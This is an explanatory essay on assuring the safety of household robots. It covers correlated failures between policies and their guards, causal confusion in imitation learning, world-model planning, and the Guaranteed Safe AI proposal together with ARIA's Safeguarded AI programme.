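The example also shows how little of the shell anyone can verify. Engineers could prove, under assumptions about speeds and braking, that the action gate keeps the pan out of a given zone, but not that the monitor will recognise the child or detect that the pan is hot. In his review of eleven lines of research, Or makes a related point. Each supplies some of the necessary checks, but none supplies a complete check that also covers whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable enough to act on.

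### When the guard makes the same mistake

A guard that relies on the policy's perception will approve a motion into a child whom the cameras have missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even a guard that uses a different model from a different company may fail in the same situations as the policy, because the two may have learned from much the same data.

The effect can be large. Suppose the policy proposes something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in

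1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tasks

Now suppose that half of the policy's dangerous proposals come from errors that the guard always shares, such as mistaking a glass door for an open one. The rate becomes

1/1,000 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 2,000 tasks

which is about 50 times as high. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how far two models depend on each other, but they don't offer one. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the authors, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, agree that different components generally make a system more reliable. The difficulty, they write, is to show how much the difference helps in a particular case.

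One recommendation is to make the last line of defence very simple and give it its own sensor, like the automatic emergency braking in many cars. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short program decides when to brake. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a guard within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph.

A guard this simple may brake hard for a harmless object, and hard braking can cause a collision from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. If the main system classified an object on the road as a cardboard box, it might plan to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The middle system, which is less confident that the object is just a box, could change lanes earlier as a precaution.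 Nobody has to prove that the middle system is safe, because its only job is to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake.

For a household robot, the equivalent of the radar might be a limit on the force in each joint, or a temperature sensor in the gripper that lowers the arm's top speed when it holds a hot pan. Neither depends on recognising a child, so both still work when the robot's entire vision system misclassifies her as a coat on the floor. They can limit how hard the arm hits her and how fast the pan is moving, but they can't keep the pan away from her.

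## Causal models and world models as a basis for safe robots

A limit on force works even if the robot completely misunderstands its surroundings. But to keep a hot pan away from a child, the robot has to predict where the child might go and what its own movements will do. Some researchers therefore want robots to have causal models, which predict the effects of changing something as well as what usually occurs together. The most ambitious proposal would use models of the world to prove that a whole AI system is safe.

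### Seeing a light and switching it on

Suppose a car records its driver ten times a second. She brakes for two seconds in every 40, so she is braking in 20 of every 400 frames. A dashboard light shows when the brake is on, with a delay of one frame. The light is therefore on in 20 frames, and in 19 of them she is still braking:

P(brake | light on) = 19/20 = 95%

Now someone connects the light to a hidden switch and turns it on at random moments. The driver ignores it and brakes as often as before:

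P(brake | do(light on)) = 20/400 = 5%

Here do(…) denotes an intervention, meaning that someone sets the variable from outside. The first figure describes a correlation and the second the effect of an intervention, and a causal model has to get both right.

Such a model consists of a graph, whose arrows lead from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable that depends only on its direct causes. If the driver brakes for pedestrians, the model is

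P(pedestrian, brake, light) = P(pedestrian) × P(brake | pedestrian) × P(light | brake)

To predict the effect of setting the light, we delete its factor, P(light | brake), and keep the other two. Braking then depends only on the pedestrian. A model with both arrows reversed, from light to brake and from brake to pedestrian, could fit the recordings just as well, but it would wrongly predict that switching on the light makes the driver brake.

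### Braking because the light is on

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that a network that imitates this driver can make the same mistake. They compare two identical networks, one that sees the road and the dashboard and one with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but only the masked one drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on.

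In the example above, a network that copies the light would be right in 398 of 400 frames, or 99.5%. On the road it would never brake, because the light is off when the car sets out and comes on only if the network brakes. Testing it on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this failure in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. They added the previous action to each network's input, which should make the tasks easier. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting the expert's recorded moves but worse at playing.

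They also point to an earlier driving test in the video game GTA V, which compared a network given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The network given past positions predicted recorded driving better, but it drove only 54% as far as the other and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tasks because the number of collisions varied a lot between runs, and extra inputs can hurt a network for other reasons.

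Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program inferred people's preferences from their choices between pairs of recorded motions. Even after many choices, the program still confused causes with things that merely accompanied them.

### Finding the causes by experiment

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to experiment. They divide the observation into n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The method has two stages:

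1. Train a single network while hiding a random selection of variables each time, and tell it which ones are hidden. This produces a policy for every possible set of causes.
2. Try out some of these policies and record the total reward of each. A simple regression then estimates how much each variable helps, and the method keeps the ones that do.

In the car example, policies that can see pedestrians would drive well whether or not they can see the light, while policies that see only the light would drive badly. If it is too dangerous to let bad policies drive, the method can instead find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them.

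On the hill and hopping robot tasks, trying out policies identified the correct causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to match it on the hopping robot. For the three Atari games, the team first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. Trying out policies then helped in every game, but asking the expert did not work.

These tests used artificial distractions in simple simulations, and de Haan and colleagues left realistic driving to future work. Trying out policies on a real car is also dangerous, because they may include one that ignores pedestrians. Trying them in a simulator makes sense if the simulator includes whatever causes the confusion.

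The method also needs variables that separate causes from distractions. When the team mixed up the variables of the hill task, the score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that such an algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. With 30 variables, there are about a billion possible sets. De Haan and colleagues avoid trying them all by estimating a separate weight for each variable, though this could fail when two variables matter only in combination.

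### What a robust agent has to know

If causal confusion makes robots fail in new situations, perhaps every robot that copes with new situations must have a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind, proves a version of this.

They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. They consider distribution shifts that come from interventions on the surroundings, such as moving an object or adding noise to a measurement, and they tell the agent which shift has happened. Suppose its regret is at most δ after every shift in a sufficiently large family. Then its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model P′, with

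|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v that influences the outcome. The error limit γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a robot must cross a kitchen either fast or slowly without seeing whether the floor is wet. Going slowly earns 0 points. Going fast earns 1 point on a dry floor and −4 on a wet one, where the robot slips. If the chance of a wet floor is p, going fast earns 1 − 5p points on average, so the best robot goes fast only when p is below 20%.

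To find out what p is, we tell the robot that with probability q someone will pour water on the floor, and raise q until it switches to going slowly. At that point

q + (1 − q)p = 0.2

If it switches at q = 1/9, then p is 10%. Next, we make the dishwasher leak. The robot now goes slowly from the start, so we tell it that someone will dry the floor with probability q. It switches to going fast when (1 − q)p = 0.2. If it switches at q = 2/3, then p is 60%. We have learned from its choice of speed that a leak raises the chance of a wet floor from 10% to 60%, which is a causal relation.

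An imperfect robot gives us a less precise estimate. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, it might switch when the total chance of a wet floor is anywhere from 18% to 22%, so our first estimate would be between about 8% and 12% instead of exactly 10%.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of these interventions. The best decision must depend on the surroundings, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced problems in which a variable makes no difference to the average result. Most importantly for robots, the agent's action must not affect the outcome by changing the surroundings. The example meets this condition because the robot's speed doesn't make the floor wet, but a robot that moves a cup would violate it. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such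 cases because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this in the paper.

### An argument for both sides

The theorem supports the claim that robots need causal knowledge, but not the further claim that engineers have to build that knowledge in, because the theorem holds for any agent design and training method. A VLA that coped with enough variation would also have learned a causal model.

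Richens and Everitt add that training an agent with a simple reward may not be enough, because the causes must be identifiable from the training data. Recordings of a driver alone may not reveal whether a light caused the braking or the braking turned on the light. Today's VLAs are also far from meeting the theorem's condition, because moving the camera makes them fail much more often. The theorem therefore doesn't show that they have good causal models.

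Even if a VLA did have such a model, an inspector might not be able to use it. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct the model by querying the agent about a huge number of interventions, but it doesn't show that the model exists as a separate part of the network. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) tries to identify only the parts of an agent's internal world model that its behaviour reliably supports.

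Causal knowledge also doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem concerns agents that do well on some measure of success. If that measure rewarded speed and left out the risk of slipping, a robot could understand leaks perfectly and still race across the wet floor.

### Planning with a world model

A more practical way to give a robot causal knowledge is to train a world model that predicts the results of its actions, like the ones inside latent safety filters. The robot can then plan by solving

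choose a₁, …, a_H to minimise the distance between the predicted state after H steps and the goal

The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this approach, and wants the model to predict an abstract representation of the scene instead of every pixel. *World Model for Robot Learning* traces the basic idea back to control theory and early robot planning. It also describes other designs. In some, the robot predicts a desirable future and works out which actions would lead there. In others, one network predicts the future and the actions together.

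A world model needs data that show what different actions do in similar scenes. If human demonstrators always slow down near a glass, their recordings don't show what happens when the arm arrives too fast. *World Action Planner* (2026) adds this kind of data by replaying demonstrations with random noise in the actions. The noise serves the same purpose as the hidden switch on the brake light, because it changes the action independently of the scene. The world model learned from 30 demonstrations and 70 noisy replays for tasks that combine familiar steps, and from only 5 demonstrations and 10 replays for new layouts.

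The system did better than a version that carried out the proposed actions directly. Both versions used the same vision-language model, the same prompts for proposing actions and the same robot controller, so the comparison is a fair test of the value of looking ahead.

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares a VLA that learns only actions with four versions that also learn to predict. All four had higher average success rates on both the standard LIBERO tasks and the altered ones from LIBERO-Plus, and prediction helped especially with long tasks in another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. The only drawback was with altered instructions, where designs that closely combined prediction with the language model lost up to 2.9%. Designs that kept the two more separate had no notable loss.

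So engineers don't entirely have to choose between VLAs and world models, at least for task success. These results are much less informative about safety, because a robot that completes more tasks may still break things along the way, as the tests of successful policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* showed. As with latent safety filters, engineers also can't check the predictors' assumptions the way they could check a causal graph.

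### How a model can mislead a planner

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to show that a world model is safe. A small error can lead to an unsafe decision, and the error may persist if the robot then learns from the result.

One reason is that a planner looks for the best predicted result, and so tends to find the model's most optimistic mistakes. Suppose 100 possible shortcuts would all knock over a glass, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting a miss for each one. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut looks safe is

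1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The planner will probably choose the shortcut through the glass because it is quicker than going around. A model that is right 99% of the time can therefore lead to a collision more often than not.

A causal graph that people can read would make some errors easier to find, but it has problems of its own, the first of which is unknown variables. A person who operates a robot by remote control might lift a kettle when she hears it boil. If the robot records only images, the sound is missing from its data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls such a variable a hidden confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and other things in the recording. The robot may learn to lift the kettle when the window steams up. Analyzing the recorded images cannot restore the missing sound, but adding a microphone could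 capture it in future recordings.

The graph can also be wrong. An engineer who has read about causal confusion might tell a car to ignore brake lights. The car would be right to ignore the light on its own dashboard, but ignoring the lights of the car in front would be disastrous because they influence when a good driver brakes.

Contact physics is also hard to model, because small differences in friction or softness can decide whether an object slides, tips or stays put. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the hardest part of modeling Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot was the contact between the soft rubber of the bat and the ball. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most human players, but nobody has certified how large the approximation's error can be. A bad prediction in table tennis only loses a point, but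 it could injure someone if the robot were helping them out of a chair.

Planning also takes time. Suppose a robot considers 100 plans of ten steps each and improves them over five rounds. Even if its computer can evaluate all 100 plans at once, it has to make 50 predictions one after another. At 20 milliseconds each, that takes one second per decision. A faster model or a shorter plan would help, but the robot would still need a simple safety filter that can react while it plans.

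### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to turn world models into the basis of a proof. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped to develop the Reluplex algorithm for checking the ACAS Xu networks. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
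- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proofs for the ground vehicle and the docking spacecraft already have this structure, but the plan to extend it to very capable AI systems in complicated surroundings is new. The guarantee can be absolute, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a correct limit with more computation.

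Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety, because the system may meet situations that differ from the tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of good theory, but a bridge stays in one place and carries loads that engineers can estimate well, whereas a household robot changes its surroundings with every action.

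### What it would ask of a household robot

For a robot that carries hot pans, the specification might limit how much the robot adds to the risk of a burn:

P(burn | do(carry the pan)) − P(burn | do(nothing)) ≤ 1 in a million

This is a comparison between two interventions, so the world model has to be causal. Someone also has to set the acceptable level of risk, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally decide this together.

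The world model is much harder. By their definition, it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. It would therefore need to include how fast children run, how often the gripper slips, and what happens if the robot leaves the pan too near the edge of the counter and someone knocks it off an hour later.

It would also have to include the robot's mistakes in perception. Suppose a child approaches during one in 100 trips with a pan, and the robot fails to notice her in one of 10,000 approaches. If we cautiously assume that every such failure leads to a burn, the risk per trip is

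1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million

which uses up the whole allowance before anything else can go wrong. The figure of one in 10,000 can't come from a proof either. It would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, in homes like those where the robot will work.

The model can be cautious where it can't be exact. For example, it could make no prediction about where a person will go, and assume only that nobody moves faster than 3 m/s. Suppose the rule is that a moving pan must stay at least 0.5 m from everyone, and the robot needs four seconds to reach the counter. Ignoring the robot's own movement, a person could come within 0.5 m from a distance of

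4 s × 3 m/s + 0.5 m = 12.5 m

Very few kitchens are that large, so the robot could carry the pan only with the doors closed and nobody in the room. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the verifier can check a shorter period if a backup controller can always bring the system back to safety. If the robot could put the pan down safely within one second from anywhere on its route, the distance would fall to 3.5 m, which is still most of a kitchen. Assuming a top speed of 1.5 m/s would reduce it to 2 m, but the guarantee would no longer hold if an older child ran in.

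### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and planned to demonstrate the approach in areas such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare.

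The programme has since cancelled much of this plan. It dropped its machine-learning track, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary capabilities. The programme moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

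ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications, although first-phase projects could finish. The work was meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved wrong.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, her programme thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and the hope is to move on to physical systems as its tools mature. "Robotics in human environments" is one of many possible applications listed. The programme is due to end in 2027.

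Much of its output so far is theoretical. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, which are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In the physical application that ARIA highlights, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't address the safety of a robot that handles objects.

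ARIA says its current call for proposals is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then try to break. Robots would benefit from such software too, since an attacker who takes over a robot can make it ignore its safety rules. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Such software can keep an intruder out of a robot's computer, but its security proofs don't cover how the robot's arm moves around people.

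ARIA attributed its change of plan to the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that modelling the physical world has failed. But it leaves the hardest part of the proposal largely untested.

### Can anyone model a kitchen well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to a severely simplified version of the world. His example is the lander of the Perseverance Mars rover. Its guarantee covered only the internal workings of the onboard software, not whether the lander would reach the ground safely or its hardware would keep working.

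One of the researchers who first proposed the approach replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Similarly, a cautious model of a kitchen doesn't need to predict a child's path, as long as its limits include every path she could take. Martinez Suñe, another defender, rejects the criticism that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, pointing out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

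Critics doubt that such limits can be both true and useful. One commenter on the reply calls the idea "risible", and another asks how anyone could set sound limits on human psychology. In the pan example, it is easy to include a limit on how fast people can move, but that limit may forbid nearly everything the robot is supposed to do. To allow more, the model needs an assumption about how people behave, such as that they will step back when they see a hot pan. Adults usually do, but a toddler may reach for it.

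The first commenter is also wrong to think that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system in operation, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail. This is why the ground vehicle has a monitor that compares its motion with the proved model.

The defenders also hope that AI will make good models much easier to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler, formally checkable version of it, and correct both as they gain experience. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplified version.

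AI can safely do much of the work of finding proofs, as long as a small trusted program checks them. This could bring proofs to many more machines, especially where the physics is well understood and people keep clear of them. But the program can't check whether the model's assumptions hold in the real world, such as how rarely a gripper slips or whether every child in the house runs slower than 3 m/s.
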